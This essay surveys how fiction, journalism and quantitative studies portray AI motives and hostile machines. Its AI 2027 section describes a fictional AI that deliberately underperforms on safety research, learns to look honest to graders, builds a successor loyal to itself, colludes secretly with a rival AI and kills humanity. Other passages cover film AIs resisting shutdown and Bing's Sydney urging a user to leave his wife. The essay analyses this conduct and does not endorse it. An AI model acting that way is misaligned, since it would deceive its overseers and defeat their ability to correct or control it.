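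In Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), the first book in a series that Apple brought to television in 2025, a company rents out security units, part machine and part cloned human tissue, to guard survey teams. A "governor module" punishes any unit that disobeys. The narrator, which privately calls itself Murderbot, once took part in a massacre of 57 people, which it barely remembers, and later hacked its module. It could kill its clients and leave, but it downloads thousands of hours of television serials and keeps doing its job, without much enthusiasm, so that nobody will notice the hack.

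When another team starts murdering the surveyors, Murderbot goes on protecting its clients, even after they discover that nothing compels it to. It grudgingly explains that these clients are less annoying than most, that it doesn't want them to die, and that it is good at the work. Their leader, Dr Mensah, buys it from the company and offers it a home, where she would be its legal guardian. It slips away on a cargo ship because it does not want anyone else deciding what it should want. Murderbot is much grumpier than the robots that had to be nice, but its choices make it one of the clearest partners in fiction.

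*The Wild Robot* (2024), based on Peter Brown's 2016 novel, is also about partnership. Roz, a helper robot, washes up on an island without people and pesters the animals for a task. Her task becomes raising a gosling whose family she accidentally killed when she fell on their nest. This takes her well beyond her programming, and she eventually resists the company that comes to collect her. Her model name, ROZZUM, is apparently a tribute to Čapek's factory.

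### Software as the enemy

The Entity, the villain of the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025, is a bodiless AI that began as an American cyberweapon planted on a Russian submarine. In the opening scene of *Dead Reckoning* (2023), it shows the submarine's crew an enemy that isn't there and turns their torpedo back on them. It then spreads through the world's networks, forging whatever it needs. During one chase, it imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. Intelligence agencies have rooms of typists copy their records onto paper because they can no longer trust what their screens show.

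In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another and plans to sit out the war in a protected data vault in South Africa. Hunt's team exploits its wish to survive and lures it into a small storage device that they can unplug. The films explain how it intends to survive the war much better than why it wants one. Skynet attacked when its operators tried to shut it down, but fear of people is a weak motive for the Entity, because most governments want to own it and only Hunt is determined to destroy it. It is still a rebel, though its goals are almost entirely unexplained. Its use of forged voices and video is more believable, since these were becoming cheap to make when the first film came out.

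In the animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant named Pal starts a robot uprising after her inventor unveils her replacement and tosses her aside. ABC News quotes the inventor's belated thought that feeding people's data to a hyper-intelligent AI "was a bad thing".

### Films in the age of chatbots

*M3GAN* reached American cinemas in January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so the film cannot have been a response to it. A toy designer gives her orphaned niece a lifelike doll and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. The doll causes the deaths of a dog, the dog's owner and a bully. Up to this point it resembles Williamson's humanoids, which also take a duty to protect much too far. But when the designer tries to shut it down, it rebels and announces that it is now its own primary user. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) the doll returns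 to fight on the human side against a military robot, much as the Terminator did in his second film.

Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023) presents its machines as innocent. The United States hunts robots across Asia because it believes an AI destroyed Los Angeles with a nuclear bomb. A robot leader says that a human coding error caused the explosion and that his people want only to live in peace.

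In *Companion* (2025), Iris learns that she is a rented robot girlfriend. Her boyfriend, Josh, has unlocked her capacity for violence so that she will kill a rich man who assaults her and take the blame. He controls her through a phone app and has set her intelligence to 40 percent, but she gets hold of the phone and raises it to 100. Ava's makers in *Ex Machina* never sold her, and Roy Batty's manufacturer in *Blade Runner* is a remote figure at the top of a pyramid. Iris is a consumer product with a settings menu, and her oppressor is an ordinary customer, which is the most noticeable change in these films since people got assistants of their own to adjust.

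*Tron: Ares* (2025) was further from its audience's experience. A company prints computer programs into the real world as soldiers, who crumble after 29 minutes. One of them, Ares, deserts his maker to seek a longer life, as the replicants did, and develops a conscience. *Tron: Ares Wants to Gaslight You About the Future of AI* mocks him as a "goth bot turned hippie" and prefers his deputy, Athena, who will do anything to complete her directive. The article calls it hard to imagine one real AI growing a conscience and stopping another. Athena may be the more plausible machine, but she is no newer an idea than Ares, since stories about over-literal servants go back at least to the 1940s.

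According to the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote around the release of GPT-4o that it felt like "AI from the movies". The model's conversational voice reminded people of Scarlett Johansson's in *Her*, a film about the limits of loving software.

The two main AI thrillers of early 2026 are more about dependence on machines than extermination by them. In *Mercy*, a policeman has ninety minutes to convince an AI judge that he did not kill his wife. The judge has no ambitions of its own, and the danger is that a city has given a machine the power to execute people. In Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, a time traveller bursts into a Los Angeles diner to recruit customers for a fight against a future AI. The BFI article *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* describes an opening shot in which every customer is scrolling through a phone, pacified by AI-generated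 junk. Writing about the trailer, *Mind the Glitch* noted with some relief that this AI didn't seem very interested in saving or destroying mankind. Herbert's *Dune* had presented dependence as the danger sixty years earlier.

### Are audiences tired of AI?

Several of these films lost money. *M3GAN* cost about $12 million and earned about $180 million worldwide, but its sequel earned only about $39 million. Franklin (2026) reported in *Trailer: "M3GAN" Spin-Off "Soulm8te"* that the next film in the series would go straight to digital release on August 1. *Tron: Ares* opened to $33.5 million on a reported budget of $150 million, according to *Disney's 'Tron: Ares' tops weekend box office* (Landrum, 2025). *Mercy* cost $60 million and opened to $11.2 million, according to studio estimates published by Fortune (2026). *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* earned about $10 million in total, half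 its budget. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the risks and promise of AI, earned $1.3 million.

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, an AI-generated Chinese film about an AI apocalypse, did worst at the box office. Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, reports that it earned about $180,000 and cost $1.5 million. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* adds that the earnings did not cover the cost of AI tokens, the units of text or video that AI companies charge for.

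Mondello (2026), in *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing*, reported that American cinemas were heading for their best summer in a decade, so a general slump cannot explain these losses. Viewers may be tired of the subject, or at least of how Hollywood handles it. *Mind the Glitch* complains about lavish remakes of old stories, and calls *Her* "basically *Electric Dreams* (1984) with fewer synth-pop arpeggios".

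Each failure also has a more ordinary explanation. *Mercy* scored 20 percent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes and opened during a winter storm that closed about 250 cinemas. The previous *Tron* film opened to only $44 million in 2010, before audiences could have tired of chatbots. Jason Blum, the producer of *M3GAN 2.0*, blamed himself for moving a horror character into a summer action film. Verbinski's comedy is harder to explain because many critics liked it, but it had a small distributor.

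Films with machines in them could still succeed. *The Wild Robot* earned more than $330 million in 2024, and *The Final Reckoning* earned nearly $600 million in 2025, although most of that audience presumably came for Tom Cruise's stunts. *Toy Story 5*, in which the toys' rival is a child's tablet, took $480 million in the United States in 2026. The films that failed include one with a heroic Ares and one with a reformed M3GAN, so weariness with murderous robots does not explain the failures well either. The figures better fit the narrower claim that by 2025 AI alone was no longer enough to sell a film.

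The year's two surprise horror hits, *Obsession* and *Backrooms*, made about $263 million and $198 million in the United States. Neither film has a robot, but *Do filmmakers have nightmares about generative AI?* interprets both as metaphors for the technology. In *Obsession*, a man wishes for his friend Nikki to love him, and a demon takes over her body and fawns on him like an over-eager chatbot. In *Backrooms*, an endless maze copies the outside world badly, producing people with too many fingers. The essay allows that the directors may not have intended these parallels. The possessed Nikki also resembles Helen O'Loy, the devoted robot wife in del Rey's 1938 story, though del Rey wrote a love story and *Obsession* treats that devotion as horror.

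By the autumn of 2026, film-makers were turning from the machines to the people who build them. Siegler (2026), in *Tech CEOs*, counted four new films about technology founders and wrote that they were looking for "Dr. Frankenstein, not his monster". The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* describes the founder as moving closer to a Bond villain. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* tells the story of OpenAI. According to Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, it portrays Altman as a schemer and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever as the moral centre. Amazon MGM paid for the $40 million film and then dropped it, which Siegler attributes partly to Amazon's large investment in OpenAI. Neon took it over, and Heath (2026), in *New 'Artificial' trailer*, gives its American release date as Christmas Day.

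These films may fare no better. *The Social Reckoning*, about Facebook, opened in October to $5.5 million, against $22 million for *The Social Network* in 2010. Chitwood (2026), in *Does 'The Social Reckoning' Bomb Spell Trouble for 'Artificial,' 'Musk'*, wondered whether audiences were rejecting technology bosses as a subject. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, wrote that such films could damage the technology industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Television has meanwhile featured sympathetic machines, in *Murderbot* in 2025 and in *VisionQuest*, about Marvel's gentle android Vision, in October 2026. Valenzuela (2026), in *'VisionQuest' Review*, thought the show sloppy but found some scenes with Vision and the villainous robot Ultron compelling.

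### *AI 2027*: a forecast written as a story

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* online. It became one of the most widely discussed AI stories of the year. Presented as a forecast rather than fiction, it narrates the next few years month by month. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-4, does AI research far faster than people can follow and thinks in a form they cannot read directly.

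Agent-4's goals are to succeed at its tasks and to advance AI research. It treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance, roughly as a company boss might treat regulations. Nobody chose these goals. Training rewarded the system for getting results and for looking honest to graders who could not always check, so it learned to value results and to look honest. A companion essay describes other goals that such training might produce, with great uncertainty about which is most likely.

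Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and some of its safety research gets better, which suggests that it has been deliberately underperforming. A committee must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor makes itself so useful that officials give it more and more power. It strikes a secret bargain with the Chinese system, as Colossus did with Guardian. In 2030, when the machines no longer need people and find them in the way, they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

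Agent-4 is a rebel, but it makes a poor film villain. Its goals drift gradually away from its makers' goals, with no grievance like Ava's, no hatred like AM's and no sudden turn against them. It wins without a fight, through years of excellent service, and by the time it does anything a hero could fight, it is too late to stop it. Asimov's Machines took control in much the same way, but Susan Calvin could at least hope that they meant well.

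Telling a forecast as a story can mislead readers, because added detail makes a sequence of events feel more likely when it actually makes it less likely. If a plot needs ten events in a row, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not claim that everything would happen on schedule, and several of them expected the main events to come later than 2027. They also did not regard disaster as inevitable. In their second ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and goes back to weaker systems whose reasoning people can still read.

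## How newspapers described what machines want

Newspapers have sometimes described a faulty or misused machine as one that had turned on people, making a story out of an accident or experiment much as *AI 2027* made one out of a forecast.

### The robot that shot its inventor

In September 1932 American newspapers reported that a robot called Alpha had shot its inventor, Harry May, at a demonstration in England. In the version that Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells, May put a pistol in the robot's hand and crossed the room to set up a target. Alpha stood up without being ordered to, ignored May's shouts to sit down, shot him in the hand and went meekly back to its chair. May supposedly said afterwards, "I always had a feeling that Alpha would turn on me some day."

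According to Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011), the gun actually went off while May was placing it in the robot's hand, and the powder burned him slightly. Gizmodo found only one newspaper, in Ogden, Utah, with a similarly undramatic account, but its headline was still "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented".

Alpha could not have planned anything. When May exhibited it in a New York department store in 1934, *Time*'s Science column described a machine with its feet bolted to a platform and wires running to control cabinets behind a curtain. Its conversation consisted of 20 or 30 answers recorded on wax cylinders. May had again put a revolver in its hand, so he apparently did not mind its reputation.

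The remark credited to May implies that the robot had a long-standing grudge. A Louisiana editorial, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*, compared the shooting to *Frankenstein* and said that life had imitated art. But its writer feared a steel monster with "no brain or heart to control it", which describes a malfunction more than a rebellion. Slate quotes an Ohio editorial by Bruce Catton, published a day later, and the quoted passage matches the Louisiana editorial word for word. Both papers probably printed the same syndicated column, so one writer's interpretation could look like the opinion of many editors.

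Slate attributes the story's appeal to the Depression, when nearly a quarter of American workers had no job and many blamed machines. A musicians' union, which spent more than $500,000 in 1930 fighting recorded music in cinemas, also paid for newspaper advertisements with menacing robots. These circumstances plausibly explain why editors liked the story, but they do not show how many readers believed it.

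### Electronic brains

Newspapers in the 1940s often described computers as thinking, but rarely as wanting anything. On 14 February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator in Philadelphia. It could add 5,000 numbers in a second and calculate the path of a shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would take to land. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine. Headline writers called it a "Magic Brain" and a "Mechanical Einstein", and one Philadelphia paper said it thought faster than Einstein. The *Los Alamos Times* called it "a mathematical Frankenstein" as a compliment, because it did so much arithmetic without mistakes.

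Servility is the only one of the four motives that this machine might have. It did calculations for the army, and the *New York Post* joked that it would not look after the baby yet. Its designers objected even to the idea that it could think. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, told a schoolchild who wrote to him that a calculating machine knew only arithmetic, not algebra, and that a person had to decide which steps it should carry out.

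Journalists kept using the phrase "electronic brain" despite such corrections. Barber (1954), reporting for the *Daily Mail*, used it for an IBM computer that had translated a short Russian sentence in seven seconds. Journalists could also attribute a will to a machine when people were ignoring its output. On election night in 1952, the UNIVAC computer predicted a landslide for Eisenhower from about 5 percent of the vote. Its engineers did not believe the forecast, which turned out to be very accurate, and held it back for two hours. Jack Gould of the *New York Times* then complained that UNIVAC had "refused" to work as efficiently as a human being.

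The fear that went with the metaphor was mostly about jobs. Penn State describes cartoons in which bosses no longer need employees to think. It also describes a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, in which the business-machine industry argued against the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. In that version of the threat, the computer does what the employer wants, and the employer dismisses people.

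Martin argues that the headlines of 1946 shaped attitudes for decades, and cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which many people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. The surveys cannot separate the influence of headlines from that of films. The clippings come from all over the United States, but they are not a random sample because they came from the papers of a lawsuit over the invention of the computer.

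### Deaths in factories

On 25 January 1979 an industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. The robot was supposed to fetch parts from storage but was working too slowly, so Williams climbed into the racks, where its arm struck him on the head. His family blamed the way people had designed and run the plant. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, they argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million. IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago* adds that the sum rose to $15 million in 1984, and quotes the family's lawyer warning against a return to the idea that "people are expendable".

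Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan. He had climbed over a safety barrier to check a faulty robot and apparently switched it on by accident. The robot pinned him against another machine. Officials did not disclose the death until December. At least one American newspaper then reported in a headline that a robot had stabbed a worker to death in Tokyo, which was wrong about both the injury and the city.

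In June 1982 a New Zealand newspaper item headed *Beware of robots!* repeated a London report that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man. The man was probably Urada, although robots killed several other Japanese workers in those years. The item began by warning that the mechanical monsters of fiction were close to becoming real, but its main news was that a trade association and the British safety authorities were drawing up guidelines for factory robots. The word "berserk" suggests unexplained rage, much like that in the film *Westworld*.

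News agencies were more careful not to suggest that robots had motives. A 1985 Reuters report in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, cited the International Labor Organization's view that human error caused most robot accidents. Two years later, an Associated Press report in the same paper, *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, reported ten deaths in nine years. Six of the victims died when robots made unexpected movements, "such as turning left instead of right".

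### Facebook's private language

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published an experiment in which chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers rewarded the bots for getting good deals but not for using normal English. When the bots practised against each other, their sentences filled with repeated phrases such as "to me to me to me". The repeats may have worked as a crude shorthand, like saying "the" five times to ask for five of something. Because the researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, they changed the training to keep the language readable.

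About six weeks later, news sites reported that Facebook had shut the chatbots down for inventing their own language. Some added that the engineers had panicked, and some tabloids compared the episode to *The Terminator*. In these stories, the bots wanted to talk in secret and their makers feared what they might be planning. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

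The reports were right that the Facebook bots' wording had become hard to follow and that the researchers put a stop to it. But the bots were only learning to bargain for items such as hats. The secrecy and panic in the reports more closely resemble *Colossus*, in which two computers share a private language until the governments cut their link.

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, reporters could quote Microsoft's Bing chatbot on what it wanted instead of supplying a motive themselves. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a person. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney after an internal code name, replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it said it loved Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

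The newspaper published the transcript under a headline that quoted the wish to be alive, but Roose wrote in his column that Sydney was not sentient and was guessing which words would fit the conversation. He suggested that it might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Newspapers used this explanation again when they reported that science fiction had taught Claude to blackmail. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions, saying that very long ones could confuse the model.

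Roose asked Sydney about a hidden dark side, which invited it to confess dark wishes, so its first answers are weak evidence of what the system wanted. Its declaration of love is harder to attribute to Roose's questions, because he had tried to change the subject. Sydney's complaint was in the published record, whereas Alpha's supposed grudge was a line credited to its inventor. Readers still had to decide whether a machine that produces the words "I want" is reporting a wish.

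### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Memorable cases like these are a poor guide to what newspapers usually printed about AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing the words "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any hopes or concerns from a fixed list. The list's definition of "loss of control" referred to Skynet and *Ex Machina*.

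Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds increased steeply from late 2009. Hopes for AI in medicine grew, as did fears about jobs. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control rose late in the period to more than three times its level in the 1980s. This is compatible with the mostly optimistic coverage, because an optimistic article about medical software can include a paragraph about losing control.

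Even after this rise, the fear was rare. The workers marked it only 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than 3 percent of the paragraphs collected. Only one of three workers had to mark a concern for it to be recorded, so some marks were mistaken. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI and found that 19 percent of the marks were wrong. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions of lost control would also be wrong. The same rule applied every year, so it probably did not cause the increase, but the size of the increase is uncertain because there were so few mentions.

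Because one newspaper is a narrow sample, Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. They found a similar rise in the same fear, so the trend was not just a habit of one paper's editors.

In a 2019 study, Garvey and Maskal tested the common complaint that the news media are biased against AI. They used sentiment analysis, in which software classes text as positive, neutral or negative. Kelley, Yang and colleagues report in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021) that the results did not support the complaint. Both studies describe the press before ChatGPT, when most articles about AI covered products and research that few readers had used.

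Neither study recorded the motives that articles gave to machines. Tone is not a substitute, since an article about a missile that works perfectly may be pessimistic and one about a robot that runs away from home may be charming. "Loss of control" comes closest to rebellion, but it would also cover machines that obey, such as Williamson's humanoids.

### Tone after ChatGPT

News coverage of AI seems to have become more negative after ChatGPT appeared. The best evidence is a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo that rated news outlets on an index of "AI anxiety". *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports their finding that ChatGPT's arrival brought more articles about AI and stronger negative feeling, especially in regional media. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) adds that the coverage they studied often presented AI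 as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. This theme is broader than rebellion, because such a machine is frightening whether or not it wants anything.

Two other studies support this less directly. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Reporters were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but more critical than the usual accusation of hype implies. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines around the world, which found that most were neutral and that more of the rest were negative than positive. Outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively in about 24 percent of cases and emphasised innovation less than outlets in poorer countries did.

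This negative majority can't be compared directly with the two-to-one optimistic majority in the *New York Times*, because Fast and Horvitz rated paragraphs from one newspaper while the later study rated headlines from many. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from ChatGPT until someone applies one method to both periods.

Tone also depends heavily on the type of journalism. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* classed 78 of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health as positive and only four as negative. The articles were mostly British and from before ChatGPT. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* rated 34 of 40 science news articles, some of which discuss ChatGPT, as mainly positive or neutral. Science reporters often start from a new result that pleases researchers, so their articles may have stayed fairly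 friendly while general news became more anxious.

Tone also varied with political outlook. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a study of 7,840 articles published between May 2019 and May 2021, which found that liberal outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) lists the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* among the liberal outlets and the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post* among the conservative ones. The researchers measured tone with a program that counts positive and negative emotional words. Such a count cannot show whether writers feared a machine uprising or disliked software that turns down loan applications.

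### Headlines and pictures

A headline has room for little more than a subject, a verb and an object. "Robot kills worker" is accurate about Williams, but it presents the robot as the actor and leaves out the manufacturer and the missing alarm. The article has space to include both. However, Martin quotes the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who warned that newspapers bury qualifications deep in the text, so people who only scan the headlines can come away with a quite different idea of the science.

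The *New York Journal-American* ran its story on ENIAC under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours" and reported the War Department's caution that the machine did not replace creative human thinking. When the London *Times* used the headline "An Electronic Brain" in November 1946, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC and written a sober article about it, wrote to the editor to complain. The paper printed his letter and called the term misleading in the headline, but the British press went on using it.

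Journalists still write about machines as if they had intentions. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, lists "AI is capable of thinking for itself" among the headline claims that exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers of AI and obscure the harm it already does. An opening line can have the same effect. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) begin their *Atlantic* essay, *Robots Are Already Killing People*, with "The robot revolution began long ago, and so did the killing," but they attribute the deaths they describe, those of Williams and Urada, to malfunctioning robots. Friedrich (1980), in the *Time* cover story *The Robot Revolution*, used the same phrase for a change in how factories work, and started by explaining that the new robots did not look like Frankenstein's monster.

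Pictures can suggest a machine's motive without any text. At ENIAC's unveiling, a photographer took a group portrait of the eight men responsible for the machine, but newspapers preferred photographs of a huge room of wires and switches in which the operators looked tiny. Martin thinks these photographs made people appear to serve the machine, as the workers do in *Metropolis*.

Software is hard to photograph, and editors have often illustrated articles about AI with the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. AI researchers have complained about this for years, although counts of how often it happens are much harder to find than complaints. The films also appear in the text of articles. In its account of Williams's death, the Michigan radio station WGRD compared a parts-retrieval machine to the Terminator and "HAL 2000" before adding that real robots were nowhere near that level.

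Studies of news tone can miss the pictures printed with an article. Fast and Horvitz analyzed only the text, so an optimistic piece about medical software would count as optimistic even if an editor had put a picture of the Terminator above it. A researcher who remembers the picture and a study that rates the article as optimistic could both be accurate.

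## What the counts show about hostile machines

AI is a villain in about half of the films that have an AI character, according to the largest count, Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*. For this newsletter article, prompted by *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the writer trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia and decide whether each film had an AI character and, if so, whether that character was humanity's friend or foe. The share of villains stayed constant for seventy years. AI characters became much more common, first in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films.

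AI villains become more common when more films have AI characters, even if the share of those characters who are hostile stays the same. With AI characters in 15 percent of films and half of them hostile, about one film in thirteen has an AI villain. If AI characters appeared in only 5 percent of films in some earlier decade, the same hostile share would have produced one AI villain in every forty films. A viewer who thinks AI villains are more common now may therefore be right, even though any given AI character is no more likely to be one.

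The article presents its result as roughly a 50 percent chance that AI "will seek our annihilation". That overstates the result, because most villains do not try to wipe out humanity. HAL kills the crew of one ship, and Proteus in *Demon Seed* imprisons one woman.

### How mistakes could produce a steady half

Stat Significant reports no check of the model against human readers. This is a particular problem for the finding that half the machines were villains in every decade, because labelling machines friend or foe at random would give the same result. Even if the model is more accurate than that, its mistakes still move the measured share closer to half.

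If the model mislabels a fraction *e* of villains and the same fraction of friends, the share it labels as villains is *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × the true share. The table shows the results when one label in five is wrong and when two in five are.

| True hostile share | Reported, 1 in 5 wrong | Reported, 2 in 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |

With the worse model, a fall in the true share from 70 to 30 percent would look like a fall from 54 to 46 percent. Most people would call that flat on a chart with only a few AI films in the early decades, so the finding that nothing has changed is weaker than it sounds.

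The model could also make mistakes at the first step, identifying which films have an AI character. If 100 out of 1,000 films had one, a model that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 3 percent of the other 900 films would produce a list of 117. Of those, 27, or almost a quarter, would have no AI character.

Plot summaries add another bias. A summary of a thriller has to mention the killer, but a summary of a family comedy can easily leave out a household robot, so friendly machines are more likely to be missed. Some films also don't fit a choice between friend and foe. The article cites *Terminator 2*, which has one heroic AI and one evil one. If the model was a language model, it had probably learned about the famous films in training and may have labelled them partly by reputation.

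### Most threats fail

Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* sorts 157 films by how they end. In 20, the machines win permanently by wiping people out, enslaving them or ruling them. In 81, the AI becomes dangerous but somebody stops it, and in 56 it never threatens humanity as a whole.

The hostile share in this sample is 13 percent if a machine has to win to count as hostile, and 64 percent if it only has to pose a serious threat. Boyd suggests that the gap exists because mainstream films need a crisis and then a resolution, so the heroes stop the machine in the last act.

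A story's ending is a poor guide to how hostile its machine is. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* counts as full doom, but Colossus wants peace and was built to keep it. In *The Terminator*, which counts as a threat averted, Skynet has killed most of humanity in the future Kyle Reese comes from. Boyd also points out that the computer in *WarGames* nearly ends the world although it hates no one.

The article gives the size of its dataset as 61 films in one place and 157 in others, and it puts the odds of full doom at about one in nine, but its table gives one in eight. It also defines a fourth outcome, in which the threat continues after the film ends, but the table has no row for it. These discrepancies may be left over from an earlier version. More importantly, Boyd assembled the films to ask about doom, which could easily have favoured films with dangerous machines, though the list also includes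 the recent *Dune* films, in which thinking machines barely appear.

### Whether the machines have improved

Chris Noessel of Sci-fi Interfaces scored science fiction films and television series on how they make audiences feel about AI, from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive. He gave the *Transformers* films 0 because their good robots balance the bad ones. He gave *The Next Generation* 2 because of Data, and chose not to subtract anything for Data's evil double, Lore. Scores had trended upward for ninety years by 2017, when the average was slightly below zero.

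Much of this rise comes from where the line begins, so it conflicts less with the steady half than it seems to. The earliest works are *Metropolis* and the German film *Master of the World* (1934), both very negative, and when a year has only one or two films, they determine its average. The yearly scores then peak in the 1950s because of Gort, Robby and Robby's second film, *The Invisible Boy* (1957). From 1960 to 1980 they are neutral to bad, and after that they drift towards balance. A chart starting in 1955, about where Stat Significant's seventy years begin, would show a fall and a partial recovery instead of a ninety-year rise. The two levels are also compatible, since an even split between friends and foes would average about zero on Noessel's scale.

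According to Noessel's summary, positive portrayals of AI peaked in the 1960s. That is true only of the running average, which includes everything released up to a given year and so is slow to reflect the friendly robots of the 1950s.

The same scores show how much a viewer's impression depends on what they remember. Noessel compared someone who had seen everything with someone who knew only what had come out in the previous 35 years. For about three decades after 1973, the second viewer had a slightly more positive impression because they had missed *Metropolis*. In 2003, two *Matrix* sequels and *Terminator 3* came out, and the second viewer's impression became the more negative one. The difference was never large, and it had almost vanished by 2017.

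Noessel did all the scoring alone and admits that any single score is arguable. At least one figure in the breakdown by type of machine is also wrong. It lists robots in 84 percent of the works, bodiless AI in 42 percent, and both in 16 percent, but the first two figures would require an overlap of at least 26 percent. Noessel was also puzzled that robots and bodiless AI both scored just above neutral, while human-level and superhuman AI both scored below it. Works with both a robot and a bodiless AI might explain this, because they count towards both averages and would raise both if they were unusually positive.

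These counts cannot show whether films have become darker since 2020. Noessel's scores stop too early, and Boyd describes the films of the 2020s without giving totals for each decade. Short periods also contain too few films. If 20 AI films come out in a year and each has a 50 percent chance of having an AI villain, luck alone will usually put the hostile share anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Over five years, or 100 films, the share could still be 40 or 60 percent by luck. Counting only the most popular AI film of each year leaves ten films per decade, so a couple of lighthearted superhero sequels could hide or create a trend.

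Popular films are still worth studying because audiences are likely to remember them. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) examined nine films with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb and linked the dystopian live-action classics to pessimism about technology. If the best-remembered films are gloomier than the rest, people will overestimate how often machines in films are hostile, even if they remember those films accurately.

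### Counting words instead of machines

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) studies 565 pages of synopses, covering all 113 films about robots and AI that the researchers found on IMDb. A program called Alceste cut the text into short passages and grouped those with similar vocabulary. It placed 73 percent of the text in six groups, which the researchers named based on each group's typical words and films. The largest group, "antagonist", has 27 percent of the grouped text, and "support" has 22 percent. The others are "relationship", "production", "rule" and "institution".

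The typical words of the "antagonist" group include "door", "truck", "window" and "pistol", which turn up in any chase, whoever is chasing, so the 27 percent does not measure hostility. The group consists mainly of the *Terminator* films, the animated film *9* and *RoboCop*, whose cyborg is the hero. The "support" group is largely the *Star Wars* series, so its typical words include "imperial" and "falcon". Typical words of the "production" group include "coop", presumably the hero of *Interstellar*, and "enigma", the cipher in *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing that has no AI character.

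Shares of text also depend on the length of each film's synopsis. If fans doubled the length of the *Terminator* synopses, the "antagonist" group would grow without any new hostile machines. The analysis is more useful for distinguishing films about individual machines from films about systems, which the other film counts do not do. This division appeared when Peiro and colleagues mapped the six groups, along with one between films for and against humanity.

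For books, the friendliest-looking result comes from Beentjes (2023), in *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Beentjes started from Cave and Dihal's list of 300 works, kept the fiction from those years that was available online, and added five books, which made 39. Software then picked out the sentences about AI and counted their positive and negative words. Positive words are ahead in 34 of the books. (The thesis says 35, but its own table lists five exceptions.)

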